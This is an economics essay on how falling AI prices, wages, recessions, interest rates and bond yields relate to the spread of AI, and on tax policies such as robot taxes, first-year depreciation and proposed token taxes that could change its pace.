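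The high initial price of AI work doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives the example of a software project that costs $50,000 when AI can first complete it. If costs keep falling as fast as the most optimistic trend, the same project would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. About a year after first completing the project, AI would therefore cost the same as a person who charges $5,000 for it.

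Firms' AI bills can therefore rise even as prices fall. The cost of a given task drops quickly, but firms keep moving on to longer and harder tasks that only the newest models can do.

### Two weeks of falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question on January 31, 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The estimate comes from five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman (2026) explains it in detail in *The plunging price of thought*.

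For robots that get 3% cheaper each year, a 10% wage rise is worth about three years of falling prices. For a model whose price falls 13-fold a year, the number of days is only

365 × ln(1.10) / ln(13) ≈ 14

Other estimates of the price decline differ somewhat. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. *The Price of Progress* puts the usual decline at five- to tenfold a year. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who measured the cost of a correct answer and found a decline of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

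| Fall in price over a year | Where the estimate comes from | Days that match a 10% wage rise |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, just after a model first reaches a score | 8 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 14 |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, upper end | 15 |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, lower end | 22 |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years after a model first reaches a score | 22 |
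| 3.2-fold | Erol and colleagues, slower of two tests | 30 |

The result is between one and four weeks in every case, so the exact rate hardly matters. Higher chip rents also have little effect. If providers passed on all of Nebius's 17% to 21% increase, it would cancel three to four weeks of the average price decline. Prices could fall more slowly in the future, especially if AI companies are now charging less than their costs to win customers.

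Test scores are also a poor measure of whether a model can produce usable work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on tasks from its own staff's work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard the organization expects of its employees. When no model can do a task well enough, there is no AI price to compare with a wage.

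### Installation, checking and errors

The two-week result applies to a firm that chooses between a worker and a model and has no other costs. Most firms also have to install the AI, maintain it and check its work. Suppose an agent replaces $100,000 of labor a year. The model costs $3,000 a year, in line with the lower of Stevens's ratios, but installation, maintenance and checking cost another $102,000, bringing the total to $105,000.

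| Case | Labor replaced | Model | Installation, maintenance and checking | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100,000 | $3,000 | $102,000 | −$5,000 |
| Model price falls 13-fold | $100,000 | $230 | $102,000 | −$2,230 |
| Pay of the replaced workers rises 10% | $110,000 | $3,000 | $102,000 | $5,000 |
| Everybody's pay rises 10% | $110,000 | $3,000 | $112,200 | −$5,200 |

For this firm, a 10% wage rise strengthens the case for AI more than a year of falling model prices, or even a free model, would. Once the model is only a small part of the cost of using AI, making it cheaper has little effect, and the decision depends on how the replaced workers' wages compare with the other costs.

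That "everything else" is mostly labor too, so it matters whose pay goes up. A raise for claims clerks makes replacing them more attractive, but a raise for all office workers leaves this firm no closer to automating, because it also covers the engineers who install the agent and the specialists who check its work. A payroll tax increase covering every employee would have much the same effect.

Errors can matter more than any of these costs. Say a worker processes an invoice for $10 and an agent does it for $1, but on 5% of invoices the agent makes a $200 mistake that the worker would have avoided. Including mistakes, the agent costs an average of $11 per invoice. A 13-fold fall in the model's price would reduce that only to $10.08, while lowering the error rate from 5% to 4% would reduce it to $9.

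A lower model price can indirectly reduce some of these other costs, including those of checking and errors. When tokens are cheap, a firm can pay for a second model to check the first one's work, or use a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes. Better models may also need less installation. Estimates of token prices do not show how quickly falling prices reduce these other costs.

### Do wages drive the use of AI?

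Wages have a fairly weak effect in Svanberg and colleagues' model. When they assumed that a vision system was worth twice as much to a firm as the worker it replaced, which has much the same effect as doubling the worker's pay, the share of vision work worth automating rose from 23% to 30%. If each 1% raise has about the same effect, a 10% raise would add about one percentage point to that share.

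Wages would matter even less if firms in each industry shared an AI vision service. Li and colleagues estimate that 96.7% of vision work would then be worth automating at current wages, so higher wages could add at most 3.3 percentage points.

Few of the tasks in these models are near the break-even point. Some cost so little to automate that firms would automate them even if wages fell as far as they plausibly could, while others are done at firms too small for any plausible raise to justify the fixed costs. Svanberg and colleagues found tasks, mostly in low-wage jobs at small firms, that would not be worth automating even with a $1,000 system, as well as tasks that would justify spending $100 million.

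Minimum wages probably affect AI deployment even less, because few of the jobs most exposed to AI pay near the minimum. Stevens cites research by Eloundou and colleagues, who found that the potential effects of language models are concentrated in higher-paid, more skilled occupations. A full-time worker earns about $15,000 a year at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour and about $31,000 at $15 an hour, both well below the pay of most programmers, accountants or lawyers. Some data-entry and call-center workers may earn close to their state's minimum wage, so an increase could affect them more. American minimum-wage laws generally don't cover independent contractors, so they didn't apply to most of the freelancers in Stevens's data.

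Stevens's results are consistent with labor costs encouraging AI use, since the firms that spent most on freelancers started using AI earliest. But the results concern total spending, not hourly rates. A firm that buys 1,000 cheap translations a year has more reason to learn to use AI than one that buys ten expensive ones, because it can spread the cost of learning over more work.

Researchers could measure the effect of wages directly by applying difference-in-differences to a change in pay or payroll taxes that raised labor costs at only some firms. Firms' spending on AI, or the number of tasks they hand over to it, would be a better measure than the number of adopters, since almost any firm can afford a subscription. The effect should be largest where labor costs rise for the workers AI could replace but not for the people who would install and check it.

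## Do economic conditions predict how fast AI spreads?

An economic condition can affect AI use without helping much to forecast it. Suppose a 10% higher minimum wage raised AI adoption by 8%, as it did for robot adoption in American factories. If 20% of firms would otherwise have used AI, the share would rise to 21.6%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The share of European firms using AI rose by 6.5 points in 2025 alone. An indicator is a useful predictor only if it improves on forecasts based on the past trend and falling AI prices.

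The past trend alone predicts AI adoption well. Eurostat's figures for 2023 and 2024, 8% and 13.5%, are enough to project 2025 in the three simple ways shown in the table. The second assumes an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate.

| Assumption | Forecast for 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Same rise in percentage points | 19% | 20% |
| Same growth in the ratio of users to non-users | 22% | 20% |
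| Same percentage growth in users | 23% | 20% |

Even a perfect economic indicator could have reduced the error by only one to three points. But this result comes from a single one-year-ahead forecast, and trend forecasts are most likely to be wrong when the economy changes direction.

### Recessions

A recession could lead firms to adopt technology faster because it makes reorganizing cheaper. Suppose a factory has to stop a production line for four weeks to install new machines. If the line earns $50,000 a week in a boom and $20,000 in a slump, the stoppage costs $200,000 in the boom and $80,000 in the slump. In the growth model in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2018), firms adopt new technology and workers learn new skills mostly in downturns, when both give up less income by doing so. The same reasoning applies to AI, since an hour of staff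 training costs a firm less when it has few orders.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu studied American routine jobs, which follow set procedures, such as bookkeeping and assembly work. They found that essentially all the losses in recent decades came in downturns, and that the jobs did not return in the recoveries. But the timing of job losses is a poor guide to when the technology spread, because a firm might buy accounting software in a good year, keep its surplus bookkeepers and dismiss them only when sales fall.

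Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, come closer to measuring the change in technology. They used a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States to compare areas hit hard by the 2008 recession with areas hit less hard. Employers in the harder-hit areas raised their skill requirements more, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Capital investment also rose more in the areas and firms where skill requirements rose more.

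Two findings count against the explanation that employers were pickier because so many people were looking for work. Hiring requirements stayed high after local economies had recovered, mainly at the firms that had raised them early on, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*. Pay also grew faster in the routine office jobs where the change was greatest, which a glut of applicants would not produce. But the comparison covers a single recession, and job advertisements don't record which machines or programs a firm bought.

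Weak demand and tight credit, by contrast, discourage investment. A firm with idle machines has little reason to buy more, and a lender may refuse a loan even for a profitable project. Demand probably explains much of why German investment reacts more to monetary policy than to loan rates alone. The small and cash-poor firms that responded most to the American tax break for equipment are also the most likely to postpone a purchase when credit becomes scarce.

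For robots, delay was the larger effect at first. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 60,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2009, roughly half as many as in 2008, and about 120,000 in 2010. Hershbein and Kahn's results suggest that reorganization was the larger effect over the following years, at least in hard-hit parts of the United States. The pandemic recession of 2020 is weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary fall in demand, because remote work helped drive the spread of cloud computing.

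A forecaster expecting a recession in 2008 would therefore have needed separate automation forecasts for the slump and the recovery. The early delay might be shorter for AI because firms can pay for a subscription without borrowing. Germany offers a small test of this. Its economy shrank slightly in both 2023 and 2024, yet the share of German firms using AI rose from about 12% to about 20% between those years, according to Eurostat. The share grew by almost exactly the same proportion in the European Union as a whole. A deeper recession that cut off credit to data-center builders could have a different effect.

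### AI use and interest rates from 2022 to 2026

AI spread through European firms faster than cloud software had, and spending on data centers boomed, despite higher interest rates. The Fed held its policy rate close to zero from the start of the 2010s until the end of 2015, but the rate has been at least 3.5% at the end of every year since 2022. Someone in 2021 who knew only this future path of rates would have predicted that new business technology would spread more slowly than it did in the 2010s.

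A forecast based on interest rates would have gotten the direction wrong. Still, AI might have spread even faster at lower rates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, near the end of the year in which the Fed raised its rate from almost zero to more than 4%. Because the new technology and the higher rates arrived together, their effects can't be separated using this episode alone.

The expected effect of interest rates on adoption was also too small to detect in this episode. Even if providers had passed on the whole rise in their financing costs since 2021, about two weeks of falling AI prices would have offset it, so adoption would have looked much the same whether or not interest rates matter as theory predicts.

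A better test would use many smaller differences in interest rates. Researchers could compare the AI spending of similar firms whose loans came up for renewal just before and just after a rise in rates. They could also follow AI spending in countries whose central banks changed rates at different times.

### Wages as a predictor

Pay is hard to use as a predictor of how fast AI spreads because each may affect the other. If expensive labor encourages automation, AI might spread fastest in occupations where pay is high or rising, but AI also changes pay.

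Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, sorted American firms into five groups by how much of their employees' work language models could do or speed up, based on each firm's mix of occupations in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Starting pay in new positions then fell by 4.5% in the four most exposed groups relative to the least exposed group, and by up to 7.7% in the most exposed. Part of the pay data comes from job postings, visa applications and salary websites, and a statistical model estimates the rest.

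A firm that employs mostly programmers may differ from one that employs mostly cooks in many ways besides its exposure to AI, including how it reacts to higher interest rates. The August 2026 version of *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing occupations within the same industry, or within the same firm, in the same year. A rise in borrowing costs that affects a whole firm equally doesn't change the difference between its occupations.

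| Outcome | Lower by, in highly exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay in official data, 2024 | 6.7% |
| Median hourly pay in official data, 2025 | 4.9% |
| Pay offered in job postings, by 2026 | 8.7% |
| Starting pay in junior positions, by 2026 | 7.5% |
| Starting pay in mid-level positions, by 2026 | 3.2% |

Highly exposed here means an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure, compared with one at the 10th. For senior positions, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Azar and colleagues found no clear change in employment, but the rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved directly to another job fell by more than a quarter. Fewer outside offers would weaken their position in pay negotiations.

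All these estimates are relative, so pay in exposed occupations may still have risen. Exposure measures what AI could do, not what firms use it for. Other changes in office jobs after 2022 could explain part of the gap, although the results hold after controlling for national changes in each occupation over time.

A hypothetical example shows how this misleads a forecaster. In 2022, claims clerks and electricians both earn $30 an hour. AI then spreads quickly through insurance offices, and by 2025 clerks earn $28.50 while electricians still earn $30. A forecaster who compares the two in 2025 will find more AI in the lower-paid occupation and could conclude that low pay speeds AI adoption. A comparison of all occupations could show the opposite pattern, because language models suit many kinds of well-paid office work. Neither comparison isolates the effect of pay on AI use.

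Lower pay can also reduce the incentive to automate further. For example, an AI agent that costs $98,000 a year, including the people who check its work, saves $2,000 if it replaces $100,000 of labor. If the pay of the replaced workers falls by 4.9%, using the agent loses $2,900 instead. In occupations where AI has already spread, pay could therefore fall and automation could later slow.

A forecaster can avoid the feedback from AI to pay by using pay data from before November 2022, or pay changes with an outside cause, such as a new minimum wage. But older pay levels still reflect the kind of work people do, so the forecaster would have to compare jobs in which AI is about equally capable.

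### Bond yields as a forecast of transformative AI

High interest rates should slow the spread of AI by raising the cost of capital. Long-term rates also reflect what investors expect, so they might help predict AI's spread even if they barely affect it. A high long-term rate, however, could mean that investors expect AI to transform the economy soon.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates can be read as a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could make people vastly richer or, if it pursued goals that conflict with human values, kill everyone. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, because money set aside now would be worth little to them if they were rich and nothing if they were dead. When fewer people want to lend, interest rates rise.

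In its simplest form, the argument rests on a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, both out of impatience and because they might die. θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to ups and downs, and growth is the yearly rise in consumption. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

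Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also built a version with probabilities. In this version, the economy grows by 1.8% a year without transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The table shows how much each forecast would add to the real interest rate on a 30-year bond.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
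|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that investors put very little weight on transformative AI within ten years. If bond prices were instead badly wrong, anyone who knew better could make a lot of money by betting on higher rates.

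They also found that, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the next ten years. American and British data show the same over longer periods. The evidence is thinner than the number of data points suggests, because American records begin in 1999 and cover only about two separate ten-year periods up to 2022. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), an academic version of this work, adds long-run growth forecasts from 89 countries and reaches the same conclusion. None of this evidence shows how bond markets behave before growth of 30%.

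### Objections to the bond-market argument

Most people might expect to gain little from AI and so keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that bond prices mainly reflect the views of wealthy people, and that those who expected to become very rich would save less. They add that an economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without spreading the benefits widely.

A newer model by the economist Caleb Maresca challenges that reply. The people who expect to get rich may own shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may depend on wages that AI would reduce. Those wage earners would then save more. In the model's main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

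Uncertainty can also hold rates down, even without inequality. If everybody knows that consumption will grow by 5% next year, the equation above gives a real rate of about 6%. If there is instead an even chance that consumption will rise by 30% or fall by 20%, average growth is still 5%, but money would be worth so much more after a fall that people save in case one happens, and the real rate drops to about zero. Chow and colleagues accept that risk has this effect, but when they added a 20% chance of permanent stagnation by 2053 to their main scenario, 30-year rates still rose by 2.1 points.

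Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The academic version of the argument makes a related exception for the case where AI brings desirable new products, such as treatments nobody can buy today. People may want to save for these products however rich they expect to be. Higher growth would then have no effect on real rates, although a risk of extinction would still raise them.

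Doubts about property rights are a bigger problem for traders who use the theory than for the theory itself. If investors feared that governments would stop honoring their bonds after transformative AI, they would demand higher yields today, so this fear can't explain low yields. The hope that wealth will buy control over AI needn't lower rates either. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models richer households as ending up with control of more AI labor, and finds that interest rates rise substantially before the technology arrives. But somebody who bets on higher rates needs a working legal system to collect the winnings. A similar worry is that AI might kill everyone before the bet pays off, to which Chow and colleagues reply that a believer can still borrow cheaply now and spend the money.

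Interest rates also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Chow and colleagues argue that economic growth of 30% would outweigh other influences on rates, such as aging. Yet they attribute the two-point rise in the 30-year real rate in 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. They are probably right, but their model predicts a rise of about the same size if the chance of transformative AI by 2043 is somewhere between 20% and 45%. If other causes can produce a change that large, only a much larger rise would be a clear signal about AI.

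The ten-year Treasury yield reached 5% in September 2026, before subtracting inflation. Under the model, real long-term rates would be above 9% if investors thought there was an even chance of transformative AI within a decade. If the model is right, investors still don't expect transformative AI that soon. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates.

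### What bonds did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors saw faster progress as a sign of explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen.

Bond yields fell on average around 30 AI releases. The average declines exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted for about six weeks after a release. To see which releases counted as good news, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Most of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases after which the forecast date for general AI moved closer, and yields changed little around the other 13.

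The result is fairly solid for so few releases. Within 15 trading days of a release, the overall fall was statistically significant, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 days either side, only the result for good-news releases remained significant after this correction, and a stricter method that makes no assumption about the timing of releases didn't confirm it. Leaving out any one release made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result insignificant.

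The reason for the fall is much less clear. In the simplest model, the fall implies that each release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the loss of annual growth would total 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Maresca's explanation fits better, and so does the idea that AI enriches wealthy people who save much of what they gain. A third possibility is that AI makes the government's finances safer, but the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

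A forecaster using Chow and colleagues' rule would have taken these falls in yields as bad news about AI progress, at a time when Metaculus users were moving their predicted dates earlier. The falls are also small compared with the effects of other factors on bond yields, since the ten-year yield was higher at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022. And a software company couldn't use even a perfect forecast of transformative AI to work out how many accounting firms will use AI next year.

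### Ranking the indicators

Adding an economic indicator to the trend and prices has not yet improved any published forecast of AI's spread. The ranking below therefore starts with the trend and gives more weight to evidence about firms' use of technology than to evidence about the economy as a whole.

| Indicator | What the evidence supports | Record for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Past growth in AI use | Adoption a year ahead, within one to three points | One simple check, in Europe |
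| 2. Labor-cost increases that affect only some firms | Which firms buy robots and computers | No direct test |
| 3. Borrowing costs and access to credit | Business investment, mostly in long-lived assets and at firms that need loans | Wrong direction from 2022 to 2026 |
| 4. Recessions | A fall in purchases, then lasting changes in hiring and investment | Little visible effect in Germany's mild downturn |
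| 5. Long-term real interest rates | Economic growth over the next ten years or more, in a few countries | Yields fell on news of faster progress |
| 6. Current pay in exposed occupations | No reliable forecast of later automation | AI itself appears to lower it |

Credit ranks above recessions because researchers have measured its effect on investment many times, while the best evidence on recessions comes from one downturn. Credit's rank could change quickly. If lenders stopped financing data centers, a forecaster in 2027 would learn more from bond market data than from 2026 adoption figures, at least about how much computing capacity firms could rent.

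## Could governments use wages, taxes or interest rates to change the pace?

A factor that predicts AI's spread poorly can still be a useful policy tool. Payroll taxes barely change from year to year, so they explain little of AI's recent growth, but a government could halve or double them. The usefulness of such a tool depends on how much and how soon it would change the use of AI, whether it would affect AI more than the rest of the economy, and what side effects it would have.

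### Interest rates

Fornaro and Wolf (2021), in *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation*, added interest rates to Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. In the simplest version, a single interest rate makes machines and workers equally expensive in every task that either could do. Firms automate all of these tasks when the rate is lower and return them to workers when it is higher. The break-even rate is 10% for the $100,000 machine in the earlier example, which wears out at 15% a year and replaces $25,000 of labor a year.

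Low interest rates have two opposite effects on employment in this model. They raise demand, so firms need more workers, but they also encourage automation, so firms need fewer workers for the same output. The first effect comes sooner because firms need time to install machines. If a central bank keeps rates low for long enough, employment and inflation rise at first, and productivity and wages rise later. High rates have the opposite effects. In slides on the model, Fornaro and Wolf show that even a temporary rate increase can leave automation and productivity permanently lower.

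The model doesn't estimate how large these effects are, and it implies that only rate changes lasting some years matter. It also probably overstates how easily firms would go back to workers, since the German plants that Deng and colleagues surveyed almost never gave up their robots. Higher interest rates are more likely to prevent new automation than to undo what firms have already installed. Even that effect would be weak for AI, because a few weeks of falling AI model prices can offset a large rise in providers' financing costs.

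Using interest rates to control the pace of AI deployment would also require a central bank to neglect its main job. The Fed's legal goals are stable prices and maximum employment. If AI quickly replaced many office workers, unemployment would rise and inflation would probably fall, and both would be reasons to cut interest rates. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the cut would encourage more automation. To slow AI, the Fed would have to raise rates while people were losing their jobs, and home builders and small firms would suffer most of the damage. Fornaro and Wolf conclude instead that when machines become able to do more tasks, the economy may need lower interest rates to avoid lasting unemployment.

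### Minimum wages, payroll taxes and wage subsidies

A government could try to slow automation by making labor cheaper, but if it does this by lowering wages, workers pay for it. Cutting a $15 minimum wage by 10%, for example, would cost a full-time worker on that wage about $3,100 a year. If American factories responded to the cut as they did to past increases, about ten fewer firms in 10,000 would adopt robots, given an adoption rate of 1.3%. If each of the 10,000 firms had ten such workers, those workers would lose about $310 million a year, or $31 million for each firm that didn't adopt robots because of the cut. Cheaper labor might also lead firms to hire more people, but that would be a separate benefit from slower automation.

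Few of the jobs most exposed to AI pay near the minimum wage. Payroll taxes affect far more of these workers, and a government can cut them without reducing anyone's take-home pay. Acemoglu and colleagues put the combined American rate for employers and employees at 15.3% in 2018 on earnings up to $132,900, which only about one earner in 20 exceeded. But a general cut would barely slow automation, because it would also lower the cost of the people who install AI and check its work. Workers may also get higher pay after the cut, which would raise employers' costs again.

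A wage subsidy can be more precise, because a government can limit it to jobs that AI threatens, but it can cost a lot for each job it saves. If a government pays employers 10% of the cost of a million clerks at $50,000 a year each, it spends $5 billion a year. If this saves 20,000 jobs, each one costs $250,000 a year, because most of the money goes to employers who would have kept their clerks anyway. Firms would also have a reason to classify more of their staff as clerks. As AI got cheaper and better, the government would have to keep raising the subsidy to save the same jobs.

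### How American taxes favor machines

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective tax rate on labor is 25.5% to 33.5%. This includes payroll tax, income tax of about 10%, and the loss from paying people partly in benefits, which workers value at about 65 cents on the dollar. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% and later 5%. More generous depreciation rules account for about half of that decline.

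The tax on a machine can even be negative. If a corporation borrows to buy a machine and deducts its full cost in the first year, the effective tax rate is roughly the bondholders' tax rate minus the corporation's. The researchers put the average rates in 2018 at about 16.8% for bondholders and 17.5% for corporations, which gives a subsidy of about 0.7%.

In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%. The gap between labor and capital taxes therefore encourages automation in this model, but most of the automation would happen without it.

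If the government couldn't change the other taxes, the model's best automation tax would be 10.15%. Firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than the tax rate. The machine in the earlier example, which saved 8%, would no longer be worth buying, but one that saved 20% would. Employment would rise by 1.14%. The economy would lose little output, because the tax would stop only the automation that barely saved money. A general tax on equipment would be less precise because it would also discourage firms from buying better machines for work that nobody wants to give back to people.

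Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this reasoning leaves out what workers do next, since a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other useful work in the store. ITIF's *How MIT’s “Work of the Future” Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) argues that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. The American factories that gained most from bonus depreciation did hire more people, which supports the critics where machines need operators, but less so where software does a whole job alone.

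Much of this tax gap doesn't apply directly to firms that rent AI. They can normally deduct both subscriptions and wages in the year they pay them. They pay payroll tax only on wages, so that tax still favors AI. The depreciation rules help the company that owns the chips, and its customers gain only if it lowers its prices.

### The 2025 deduction rule

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, permanently restored the full first-year deduction for equipment that firms acquire after January 19, 2025. Under the old law, the bonus deduction had shrunk to 40% and was due to disappear. Chips, servers and most cooling equipment qualify, but the shell of a data center generally doesn't.

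Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips and pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21%.

| | No bonus depreciation | Full first-year deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved in the first year | $42 million | $210 million |
| Tax saved over six years | $210 million | $210 million |
| Value today of all the tax saved, at 7% interest | $187 million | $210 million |

The deduction is worth about 2.3% of the chips' price and lowers their yearly cost by about 3%, which alone would have little effect on construction. But it also gives the company an extra $168 million in the first year, and past tax breaks worked largely by giving companies cash early. Early cash matters more to hyperscalers now that they spend nearly all of their operating cash flow on building.

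The rule helps profitable owners of equipment most. A young AI company with losses has no tax bill to reduce, so it must carry the deduction forward. An accounting firm that rents its AI gets almost no direct benefit.

*Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner each proposed ending the full deduction for data centers in the summer of 2026. Economists at the Tax Foundation warn that builders could move abroad, but Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who wants to end the industry's subsidies, expects companies to build American data centers without them. If Lincicome is right, the change would raise money but hardly slow construction. That seems the more likely result for the largest companies as long as power connections are scarce. Smaller builders depend on loans, so losing the early cash from the deduction would affect them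 more if they had taxable profits.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea has come closest to testing a robot tax. Its government had long given firms a tax credit for part of the cost of automated equipment. In 2018 it cut the credit from 5% to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, but left it at 7% for small firms. A medium-sized firm that bought $100,000 of robots therefore paid $2,000 more in tax. Newspapers called the cut a robot tax, although the government was still subsidizing robots.

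A study by Braun and four colleagues, included in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026), compares South Korea with Japan. After the reform, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots than if they had followed the Japanese trend. Within South Korea, installations fell most in industries where many firms lost part of the credit. Affected firms also cut yearly investment by about 3% of total assets, compared with similar firms that kept the full credit.

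These effects look too large for such a small change in cost. The reform raised the after-credit price of a robot by about 2%. If that alone caused a 30% fall in purchases, each 1% rise in price would reduce purchases by about 14%. The fall in total investment is even harder to explain. It equals almost half the average investment rate in the sample, though the credit covered only automation and only about a quarter of large firms claimed it.

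The timing also raises doubts. Korean robot installations began to fall in 2017, when the government announced the reform, but they should have risen that year because firms that expected a smaller credit in 2018 had a reason to buy early. The government also raised other taxes and cut research credits for large firms, and firms may have taken all these changes as a sign of less support to come. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a targeted tax can reduce robot purchases than it is of the size of the reduction.

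Employment at affected firms didn't clearly change on average. It rose at firms with easy access to money, and their sales and profits also improved. This suggests the old credit had led them to buy some machines that weren't worth the price. Braun also cites Kang and colleagues, who found that employment rose by about 3.8% at affected firms with yearly revenue of roughly $40 million to $150 million, while earnings per worker fell.

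### Should governments tax robots?

Many economists argue that a government should let firms produce as cheaply as they can, then tax the people who gain and help those who lose. A robot tax, they say, makes the economy produce less, leaving less to share. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this conclusion holds if the taxes on labor and capital are already at their best levels.

The case for a robot tax rests on the limits of the income tax. Tax officials can see that two people each earn $40,000, but not that a robot is about to lower one person's wage. A robot tax protects that worker's wage directly by maintaining demand for routine work.

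In the model in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, the government should tax robots while people who chose routine jobs before automation are still working. Once those workers retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people have been able to choose other jobs. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning also find a reason for a tax, but they estimate the best rate at only 1% to 3.7%. They show that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows, because the rate depends on how much one more robot would change wages.

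Other models don't support a robot tax. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) compares four kinds of tax in a model of the American economy where automation displaces unskilled workers. In the main scenario, the best robot tax is zero.

Even the models that support taxing robots don't justify a tax large enough to change the pace of deployment much. If robots get 3% cheaper each year, the price drop would offset a 3.7% tax in about 14 months. Guerreiro and colleagues would end the tax after a generation because young people can avoid routine work. AI could strengthen the case for keeping it longer, because students today may not know which jobs to avoid if AI keeps spreading to new kinds of office work.

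### Taxing AI use and computing power

Proposals to tax AI differ mainly in who would pay. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate. The choice matters for the pace of AI because each tax discourages a different activity.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the US House in August 2026, would tax large AI companies on either the value of the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever came to more. The rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

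At these starting rates, the tax would hardly slow AI. The price of a given level of AI ability falls by 3% in about four days at the average rate of decline that Roodman and Bye estimate. A tax would have to reach about 1,200% to offset one year of that decline. A higher rate during mass unemployment would have more effect, but it would come after people had lost their jobs. The rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

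A fixed charge per token, by contrast, would slow AI deployment more as AI gets cheaper, and it would fall most heavily on the cheapest models. In May 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reported. A 50-cent tax would add 10% to the $5 that OpenAI charged for each million tokens GPT-5.5 read, but 250% to the lighter model's $0.20 price. If the $5 price fell 13-fold, to 38 cents, the same tax would more than double it.

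Supporters of an AI tax usually want it both to slow job losses and to pay for help for workers. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that these aims conflict, since a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively, because much of AI's profit is likely to go to the owners of capital.

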